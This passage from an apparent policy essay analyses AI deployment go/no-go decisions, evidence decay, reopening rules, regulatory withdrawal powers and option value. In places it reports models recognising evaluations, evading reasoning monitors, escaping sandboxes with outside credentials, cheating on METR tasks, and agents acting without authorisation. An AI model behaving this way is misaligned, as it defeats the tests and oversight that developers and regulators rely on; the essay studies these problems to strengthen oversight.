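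The numbers are invented, and companies rarely have good estimates for any of them. "Safe" and "unsafe" are simplifications, because a model might be safe for a bank's programmers and unsafe for the general public. The last step also assumes that unsafe models that pass the test are as likely to have the incident as those that fail. If the test catches the models most likely to have it, the incident should move the estimate by less than a factor of 20.

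Still, writing down even rough numbers makes a company state how strong the evidence would have to be to change its mind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He mostly agrees with the decisions but wants to know what higher score would have changed them.

### Why a sound verdict expires

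A gate decision applies to a particular system in particular conditions. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an AI agent as a combination of a prompt, a set of tools, a model and the program that controls them. If a company changes any of these, it has a different agent, and the old test results may no longer describe it. The paper gives the example of a customer-service agent that routes 93% of requests correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the model without announcing it.

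The simplest way for a gate's evidence to go out of date is for a later checkpoint to replace the one tested. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on one of its cyber tests. The earlier one succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. A company whose criterion for a "go" was success in fewer than half of the runs would have approved the earlier checkpoint and rejected the later one.

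Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show that the model really improved. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time by chance. But if the gate depends on whether the model can carry out the attack at all, the earlier checkpoint's three successes were already enough to show that it could.

Testers often evaluate a slightly different version of a model from the one the company releases. For the human trials of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do. It considers that snapshot representative. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's result is therefore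 a conservative guide to the released model, but it also means that Anthropic had a stronger version in-house than its customers ever saw.

Companies also carry evidence over from one model to the next. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the new model below the threshold for developing new weapons, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses. This comparison saves a lot of work and is reasonable for one step, but after five or six modest steps the latest model could be much more capable than the one experts examined most thoroughly.

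Better prompts and tools can make an unchanged model more capable. Teams in the human trial of Mythos 5.2 reported significant trouble with the software around the model, according to the passages that thezvi quotes from the system card. Their results therefore partly reflect that software, and a future team with better tools might get more out of the same weights. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools and for a certain amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new safety case. The buffer relies on a forecast of how fast tools will improve.

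New uses can take an unchanged model outside the scope of its safety case. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos. An argument that the risk is low because only a small group of vetted users has access weakens as that group grows. How people use a model matters too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in the real world. A user who gradually changes the context over a long conversation may get an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked directly.

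A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because it could behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In the worked example, unsafe models passed 30% of the time. If they learned to spot the test and passed 80% of the time, 160 unsafe models would pass alongside the 760 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model was unsafe would rise from 7% to 17%. The decision would change from go to no-go, even though the company's only new information was about its test.

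Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In the same round of tests, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. Opus 5.5 suspected testing less often and had a similar rate, 3.3%, so test recognition is unlikely to fully explain the low rates.

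OpenAI has the same problem. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and studies of the model's inner workings. It would be harder for a model to get past all of these checks than to pass one test, but nobody knows how much harder.

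### What to do with an inconclusive result

A test can fail to produce a result, as happened when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. But Sol often cheated by breaking rules or exploiting loopholes, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

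R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours, with a 95% range the model could plausibly fall in of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

If a company had said beforehand that it would not release a model with a horizon above 40 hours, the go/no-go decision would have depended entirely on the scoring rule. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the less cautious one here because it lowers the estimate of what the model can do. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's ability, since a model that finds a loophole may not be able to do the task properly. A company should choose the scoring rule when it sets the criterion,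 before anyone knows which rule would let the model pass.

More runs help when a result is merely noisy, but they would not have solved METR's problem. Bhardwaj proposes that tests of AI agents return pass, fail or inconclusive, where inconclusive means there were too few runs to tell. He estimates that it takes about 100 runs to detect a drop of ten percentage points reliably. Running each of 50 scenarios 100 times at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000. That is a lot for a small software team, but a company that trains frontier models can easily afford it and has little excuse for stopping at ten runs. The company does need to fix the number of runs in advance, because if it keeps repeating a test, it will eventually get a pass by luck.

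Sometimes a test stops being useful. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but neither is evidence that the model is safe, and Anthropic went ahead with the release.

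A gate should not count an inconclusive result as a pass. In the worked example, an uninformative test leaves the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%, above the 10% limit. The decision should then be a hold until the company has done, say, 300 more runs or a test with human participants. If inconclusive results counted as passes, a company that wanted to launch would have an incentive to run small, vague tests.

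The drawback is that a hold could become permanent, since even a long study like Anthropic's laboratory trial can end without a clear answer. The company can avoid this by assuming the worse answer and adding safeguards to match, as Anthropic did at level 3, or by releasing the model to fewer people. Both options require the company to have the safeguards and good evidence that they work.

A test that is inconclusive on one question can also provide good evidence on another. METR could not establish how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, but it found that the model cheated unusually often, which matters when deciding whether to let it work unsupervised. Later models may be easier to measure. The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in its tests only 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.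 But the model also shows more signs of recognising evaluations, so a gatekeeper would want to see a similar rate in its ordinary work before relying on that figure.

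## What it means to reopen a gate decision

Reopening a gate decision means deciding the same question again, under the same criterion, because someone has learned something relevant. Suppose the company with the 99% requirement improves its misuse filter until it blocks 993 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, and the executive approves a launch in June. In August the company tries 1,000 new requests of the same kinds, and the filter blocks only 979. If the executive asks again whether customers may use the model behind this filter, and still requires 99%, she is reopening the decision.

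Reopening the decision doesn't commit her to changing it. She might find that the August test was faulty and confirm the go. If she restricts or withdraws the model instead, she reverses the decision.

### Four acts that resemble reopening

If the executive responds to the August result by lowering the requirement to 97%, she is revising the criterion, and the model passes without any new evidence in its favor. Anthropic revised a criterion when it replaced its pledge to pause. A company can have good reasons for revising a criterion, but they should concern the criterion itself (perhaps it measured the wrong thing) and should apply equally to a model the company is in no hurry to sell.

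If the company wants to offer the model to schools in September, it has reached the next gate. Because the users are different, that decision doesn't settle whether existing customers should keep their access. Similarly, a company that fixes a problem in its next model still has to decide what to do about the one already in use.

A go decision can also come with conditions. Suppose the executive said in June that sales must stop if the filter blocked less than 98% in a monthly test. The August figure is 97.9%, so an engineer can close access without asking her, because she has already decided that sales must stop. If she had instead made a result below 98% a trigger for reopening the decision, she would have had to decide again in August, and sales might have continued.

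Routine patching is the hardest of the four to separate from reopening. Engineers often adjust filters, and fixing a misspelled rule doesn't require reconsidering a launch. A useful test is whether the executive would still have said go in June if she had known about the flaw. If not, the company should reopen the decision even if engineers can fix the flaw by Friday, because someone has to decide whether customers keep access until then.

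### Hard cases

A gate decision can be reopened without new data. Suppose an engineer rereads the June results and finds that 400 of the 1,000 requests were also in the filter's training data. The filter blocked all 400 of those but only 593 of the other 600, or 98.8%. Without running another test, the company now knows that the June result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol are less clear-cut because the result depended on how METR scored cheating. If a company had specified the scoring rule in its criterion, anyone who later proposed a different rule would be asking to revise the criterion. The company would have a reason to reopen the decision if the graders had misapplied the original rule.

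Whether a rival's release is relevant depends on the criterion. If the criterion is that the company's own filter blocks 99% of requests, the release is irrelevant. But OpenAI's advisers consider how much risk other companies' models already pose, and under a criterion like that, a rival's release of an equally capable model could properly reopen a no-go decision. OpenAI also has a separate power to lower its own requirements after a rival's release, but using it would revise the criterion.

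A new chief executive's dislike of a predecessor's decision isn't a reason to reopen it, because it reflects no new information about the model. This is much easier to see when the criterion is numerical than when it is only that senior leaders are "satisfied" with the risk, as in the US agencies' guidance on incidents.

Even a staff member's doubt without data can matter when the original decision was close. In the worked example, a model that had passed its test still had a 7% chance of being unsafe, against a limit of 10%. If colleagues voice such doubts 1.5 times as often about unsafe models as about safe ones, one doubt raises the chance to almost 11%. Had the chance been 1%, the same doubt would have raised it only to about 1.5%. Companies rarely know how reliable their employees' hunches are, so it usually makes sense to check the employee's concern quickly first, and then decide again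 if the check finds something.

### What a reopening rule has to settle

A company that accepts this definition still needs a rule that specifies what counts as new evidence, who may request a new decision, who considers the request, who bears the burden of proof, and whether work continues in the meantime.

A reasonable standard for reopening a gate decision because of new evidence is that the evidence could plausibly change the decision. This excludes trivial findings and makes close decisions easier to reopen than clear ones.

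If only the chief executive can call for a new decision, people with bad news have to take it to the person who may least want to hear it. If anyone can, the company may spend too much time on reviews. A middle course is to let a few people outside the launch team, such as the head of safety or a board committee, demand a hearing. The original decision-maker knows the case best but has a reputation to protect, while a new panel has less stake in the first decision but has to learn the case.

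The answers to the last two questions often determine the outcome, because many reviews end without a clear answer. Suppose the company spends 30 days reviewing its August result and concludes that the chance of the model being unsafe is between 5% and 15%. The limit is 10%, so it is still unclear whether the model exceeds it.

| Burden of proof | Sales continue during the review | Sales stop during the review |
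|---|---|---|
| Those who want to stop must show that the chance is above 10% | Nothing changes | Sales stop for 30 days, then resume |
| Those who want to continue must show that the chance is below 10% | Customers use the model for 30 more days, then lose it | Sales stop at once and do not resume |

The evidence and the criterion are the same in all four cases. Continuing a training run during the review can decide the matter by itself. If the run has 25 days left and the review takes 30, the run will be over before anyone can stop it. Pausing also creates pressure, because everyone involved will know how much it costs. If idle chips cost $2 million a day, a 30-day review costs $60 million.

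In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that GPT-6 Astra should leave public use immediately if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety and monitor it effectively, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). This puts the burden on the developer. No developer can guarantee safety, so his call to reopen the decision becomes a call to withdraw the model. His demand is also stricter than OpenAI's own criterion, so it is partly a call to revise that criterion.

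### Reopening a no-go

A company can also reopen a no-go decision. Suppose the executive refused the launch in May because the filter blocked only 985 requests, and someone then discovers the graders had marked 10 correct refusals as failures. The true figure was 995, so she should decide again. If engineers instead build a better filter, the company is submitting a changed product rather than reopening the decision, much like a team that Cooper's gatekeepers have sent back to repeat a stage.

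Never reopening a no-go decision would be wasteful. In the worked example, the test stopped 180 of 1,000 models, and 40 of those were safe. But the people who want to launch have a reason to keep asking for retests, and each retest gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. An unsafe model with a 30% chance of passing each test has about a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. A company that retests a rejected model therefore has to count the failures along with the pass.

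Who bears the burden of proof can depend on whether the original decision was a go or a no-go. If the rule is that whoever wants to change the decision must make the case, the burden falls on critics after a go and on the launch team after a no-go. If the rule is that whoever wants to proceed must make the case, the burden stays with the launch team either way. The second rule is more cautious about risk, but it leaves every go open to challenge.

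### Existing duties to reassess

NIST's framework calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for procedures to respond to previously unknown risks, and for monitoring plans that cover appeals, overrides and decommissioning. These provisions give a company the means to reverse its original decision, but little guidance on when it must reconsider it. "Inconsistent with intended use" is also a narrow test, because a model that helps biologists exactly as intended could turn out to be far more useful to a weapon-maker than anyone had thought.

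The EU's Code of Practice comes much closer to a full reopening rule. Before release, a company must explain in a Model Report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives five examples of grounds for updating the report:

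- One of those foreseeable conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through more training or new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

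The fourth covers a rival's accident, but not a rival's release by itself, and the fifth covers new interpretations of existing data. A company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to an accepted reference model.

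An update requires the company to repeat the full risk assessment and apply the Code's no-go rule again. NIST's go/no-go passage doesn't include this link between a changed assessment and a new decision.

The Code is weaker on what a company must do while it reassesses a model. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. If it discovers a problem in a model already on sale, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and the Code doesn't expressly require it to suspend sales during that time.

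Outsiders can supply some of the evidence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to released models, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must also review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. That review can lead to a revised criterion, so the Code keeps revising criteria fairly separate from reopening decisions.

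Company policies are looser. The triggers for reassessment in METR's (2025) outline of a company framework concern the framework itself. Anthropic can record a higher risk in its Risk Reports without making a new decision about a particular model. OpenAI's board has the power to reverse a decision, but this is not the same as a duty to reconsider it.

### Dynamic safety cases

All these duties depend on someone noticing that an old argument has failed. Cârlan and co-authors (2024) proposed *dynamic safety cases* to leave less of this to luck. The developer ties the claims in a safety case to indicators that it monitors. When an indicator moves outside its limits, it flags the part of the argument that has lost its support.

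Anthropic has claimed that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A developer might make a claim like this depend on the model completing no more than 5% of hidden side tasks undetected. If a new measurement were 8%, the system would flag the claim and every conclusion that relied on it. Someone would still have to decide what to do, but nobody would have to remember the original document or persuade an executive to reread it.

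False alarms are one difficulty. With 50 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the company would get at least one in about 40% of weeks. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems. The indicators also cover only what someone thought to measure. A model that recognises tests could keep a test-based indicator low while its behaviour elsewhere got worse.

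Later practice has adopted parts of the dynamic safety case. The Code's list of conditions that would undermine a company's justification is a manual version. OpenAI's central system for research jobs automatically checks whether a job still has permission to run, but a dynamic safety case would also have to check whether the argument behind that permission still held.

### Powers to force a stop from outside

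A company that applies its own reopening rule can always decide in its own favour. Since 2 August 2026 (the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 93*), the European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models that it can use even if the company doesn't agree that something is wrong. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and seek access to the source code, as described on its *Article 91* and *Article 92* pages.

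Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and according to ai-act-law.eu, the company can use it to offer its own commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on restriction and withdrawal doesn't repeat that standard and relies on the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The article doesn't list stopping a training run among the measures.

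On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide, though it had no dedicated process for stopping a model (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. The new evidence may well have justified a review, but outsiders could not tell what criterion officials had used to impose or lift the restrictions. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible, and evaluations to be as transparent as practicable.

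The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licensed auditors would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, but Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model may be released. In an emergency, the government could therefore overturn a go decision that it had no part in making.

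In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training runs that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his condition that these decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements.

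Amodei also proposes capability thresholds. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that an agency would set them and companies could not train or deploy a model past one without matching safeguards. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could halt training or deployment if a model fell short. The burden of proof at a threshold seems to fall on the company, which would have to show that its safeguards met the standard, whereas the agency would presumably have to make the case for blocking a model as an unacceptable risk.

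Critics doubt that the agency could use either power well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project expect case-by-case regulation to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. Companies might then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". thezvi worries that mandatory tests and audits may not constrain companies, and that a company could manipulate its risk reports.

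This is a serious objection to an agency that must prove danger before it acts. It is weaker against one that can say no when a company fails to show that its model is safe, though such an agency would also block some safe models. Sexton also warns that government agencies can take years to act, and that a future administration could use authority over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. A published criterion, a deadline and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but would also give a company more ways to delay a stop.

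Others question whether Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, says that the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what the essay proposes. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That standard is much narrower than "unacceptable". A model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster over the next five years might well be unacceptable, but an official would struggle to call the disaster imminent.

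The president could also veto any such law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passed. He thought it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

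## The case for reopening: learning, and what can still be undone

Any rule for reopening assumes that a gate decision ought to be open to change. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The evidence at the gate is incomplete.
2. Better evidence arrives later.
3. The company can still change the decision at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, a company that refuses to reconsider is acting on worse information than it has. Few people would dispute that in general, but they disagree about how often the premises hold, which is very different for a paused training run and for weights that anyone can download.

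### Evidence before and after the gate

Tests run before a gate decision can miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Running the old tests more often would probably not have helped, because they didn't cover these kinds of failure.

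A gap in the evidence supports reopening a gate decision only if the company will know more later, and soon enough to act on it. Evidence is always incomplete, including on the day a company reconsiders, and a gap could just as well be a reason to say no-go in the first place.

AI companies argue for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated weak systems with great caution and at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

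Users try things that no tester would think of, and a million users will run into failures that a 300-task test would miss. A mistake also tends to do less harm in a weak model than in a strong one. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit those models to trusted users or release only tools that the AI developed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published one researcher's reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone just to learn the result, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a narrower complaint. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI's post subtly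 tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

The extinction argument is decisive when a mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. It is weaker against releasing a model whose failures would be limited, but the company has to know this about the model before the release.

OpenAI's argument mostly concerns what the company can learn from one system about the next. But iterative deployment supports reopening a gate decision only if the company is also prepared to act on what it learns about the model it has already released.

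### Whether learning requires a release

Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguished between *dependent learning*, which requires going ahead with a project, and *independent learning*, which does not. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without clearing the forest. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, and how much depends on how quickly the information comes.

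AI developers face both kinds of question. A company can find out whether a model can help design a virus mostly through laboratory tests, without releasing anything. It is much harder to find out beforehand how millions of people will use or misuse a model. Even then, a thousand vetted users might be enough for the company to learn most of what it needs to know, and if so, the need to learn doesn't justify giving access to a hundred million.

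*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for businesses that adopt AI. They can deploy it fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot to learn something without fully committing. In the model, a pilot has value only because it changes what the business can do when it decides later.

A company can also learn things by waiting that it can't learn from wider use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. The company may not bear all the harm it causes, and it can't scale back down. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and is adjusted as evidence comes in. Under their assumptions, it is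 also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

A speed limit of this kind is effectively a long series of small gates. By going slowly now, the company keeps the option of stopping later, before it has scaled up any further. The drawback is that people wait longer for a technology that may turn out to be safe.

The safety knowledge a company gains from a pause can also go out of date as models advance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a fraction e^(−dΔF) of that knowledge remains useful after a capability gain of ΔF, where d measures how badly it transfers to more advanced models. If d is 0.7, about half remains useful after a gain of one unit and about an eighth after a gain of three. This is a reason to pause later, closer to the models that matter most. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive,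 which is another reason to wait. But a later pause leaves the earlier models less well protected. If knowledge transfers fully and research is equally productive throughout, it is best to learn before advancing capabilities.

### What a company can undo at each gate

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. A company can often change a decision but can much more rarely undo its effects.

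A paused training run is the easiest case, because engineers can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. The company loses time and the use of its chips but keeps the model. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). After another incident in September, it stopped training its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). During that pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, so the pause produced evidence. The pause could not undo what agents had already done, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

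A company can also withdraw a hosted model, one that runs only on servers it controls, and restore access later. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn under the US directive of June 2026. Replacing a faulty update with the previous version takes more preparation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers the old prompt, settings, tool versions and stored memory. In a case study of AI agents that control machines, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that about 80% of rollbacks succeeded when conditions changed after an upgrade. The success rate for chatbots might be higher or lower.

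Withdrawing or rolling back a model doesn't recover the answers that users already have. Agents leave more behind because they also take actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes correcting an agent's own records from undoing its effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Few of the systems it covers could correct their records, and even fewer could undo their outside effects.

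A model gets harder to withdraw once people depend on it. Suppose a hospital group builds its appointment system on one. In the first week, staff could return to the old system within hours. A year later the old system is gone, and although the developer can still shut off access as easily as before, doing so would cancel thousands of appointments. A developer can also come to depend on its own model. OpenAI paused its long-running model while few staff used it, which must have been far easier than taking away a model that wrote most of its code. A developer can make withdrawal easier by keeping the previous model running and asking customers to test a fallback.

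Once model weights are stolen, the company can't take them back, and the thief can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Theft can happen long before release, as soon as training has produced something worth stealing. A decision to train is therefore reversible only while security holds. Pausing the run doesn't help much, because the company still has to protect the weights.

Published weights are just as permanent, except that the company chose to release them. It can take down its own copy but can't delete copies that others have downloaded.

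### OpenAI's delayed open-weight model

OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights in June 2025, which it had not done since GPT-2. It then delayed the release for a reason unrelated to safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it because of a result he called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*.

On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman postponed it again, this time indefinitely. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the team, also wrote that this model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder, 2025).

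This is a good reason for a delay. OpenAI was about to lose the ability to reverse its decision, so anything it could learn beforehand was worth more than it would be for a hosted model. But Altman named the work to be done, not the result that would allow a release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any result would have led to a no-go. Clark also wanted a model that the team could be proud of "along every axis", so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

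OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), 25 days after Altman's announcement. The release doesn't show whether the extra tests mattered, because reassuring results and tests that were impossible to fail would both have led to a release. After that, OpenAI could use new evidence of misuse in decisions about later models, but it could no longer withdraw this one.

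### Option value

OpenAI stood to lose what economists now often call option value, the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the concept as "quasi-option value" in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. As Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, a rational person who expects to learn more before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Participants' choices in their experiment strongly supported this.

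OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can preserve or turn into farmland. Clearing the forest can't be undone, so waiting can help, but only if the owner learns something in the meantime, such as whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. The owner can then keep the forest if it does, or still farm the land if it doesn't.

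Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If G is the later benefit of going ahead and N the later benefit of not doing so, then

option value = E[max(G, N)] − max(E[G], E[N]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what someone gets on average by learning the truth and then choosing. The second is what they get by choosing the better bet without learning it. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it.

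Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, using it produces a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 6 if it is unsafe, and the company finds out which after the first period. The first period of use is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 on average. If the company uses the model in the second period only if it is safe, that period is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
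|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release irreversibly | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Release, and withdraw the model if it is unsafe | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Wait, and release the model if it is safe | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The release is worthwhile if the company can withdraw the model later, but not otherwise. If the company has a chance r of learning the truth while it waits, waiting is worth 0.8r, compared with 0.4 for releasing with the option to withdraw. Waiting is therefore better only when r is above one half, and it is worth nothing if the company can't learn the truth without a release. The case for iterative deployment depends on laboratory research being fairly unlikely to settle the question and on the company being sure to withdraw an unsafe model.

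A company should also accept less risk when it cannot undo a release. At a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, an irreversible release is worth +0.6, less than the +0.9 from waiting, while a release the company can certainly withdraw is worth +1.2. The company should therefore wait before publishing this model's weights, but could reasonably offer it on its own servers straight away. If waiting would reveal whether the model is safe, an irreversible release is better than waiting only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1 in 13. The threshold is 1 in 7 for a release the company is certain it can withdraw.

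A company can still be right to publish weights. At a 5% chance, an irreversible release is worth +1.3 and waiting only +0.95. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher making the same point, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but the benefits may still outweigh the costs.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an unsafe model causes a loss of 60 per period rather than 6, release is worth −10.4 even with guaranteed withdrawal, because the company can't undo the first period, which is MIRI's objection. In practice too, estimates of ordinary costs and benefits can matter more than option value. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but made much less difference than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

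### A right that nobody uses

So far we have assumed that the company always withdraws an unsafe model. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q. The release is then worth −0.4 in the first period and 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 × (1 − q) in the second, or −0.8 + 1.2q in total. Releasing the model is better than never releasing it only if q is more than two thirds. The release is worth +0.28 if q is 90%, and −0.2 if q is 50%. The right to reopen the decision is worth less when the company is less likely to use it, so a company that would withdraw an unsafe model only half the time shouldn't release this one, even if its policy, contracts and software all allow a withdrawal.

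Two thirds is harder to reach than it may seem. If there is an 80% chance that executives decide to withdraw the model and an 80% chance that the withdrawal works, q is only 64%. Withdrawal can also do harm when people depend on the model. If it causes a loss of 2, for instance because hospitals have to cancel appointments, a release is worth nothing on average even when withdrawal is certain. The company should still withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, since losing 2 is better than losing 6, but on average it would have done just as well never to release it.

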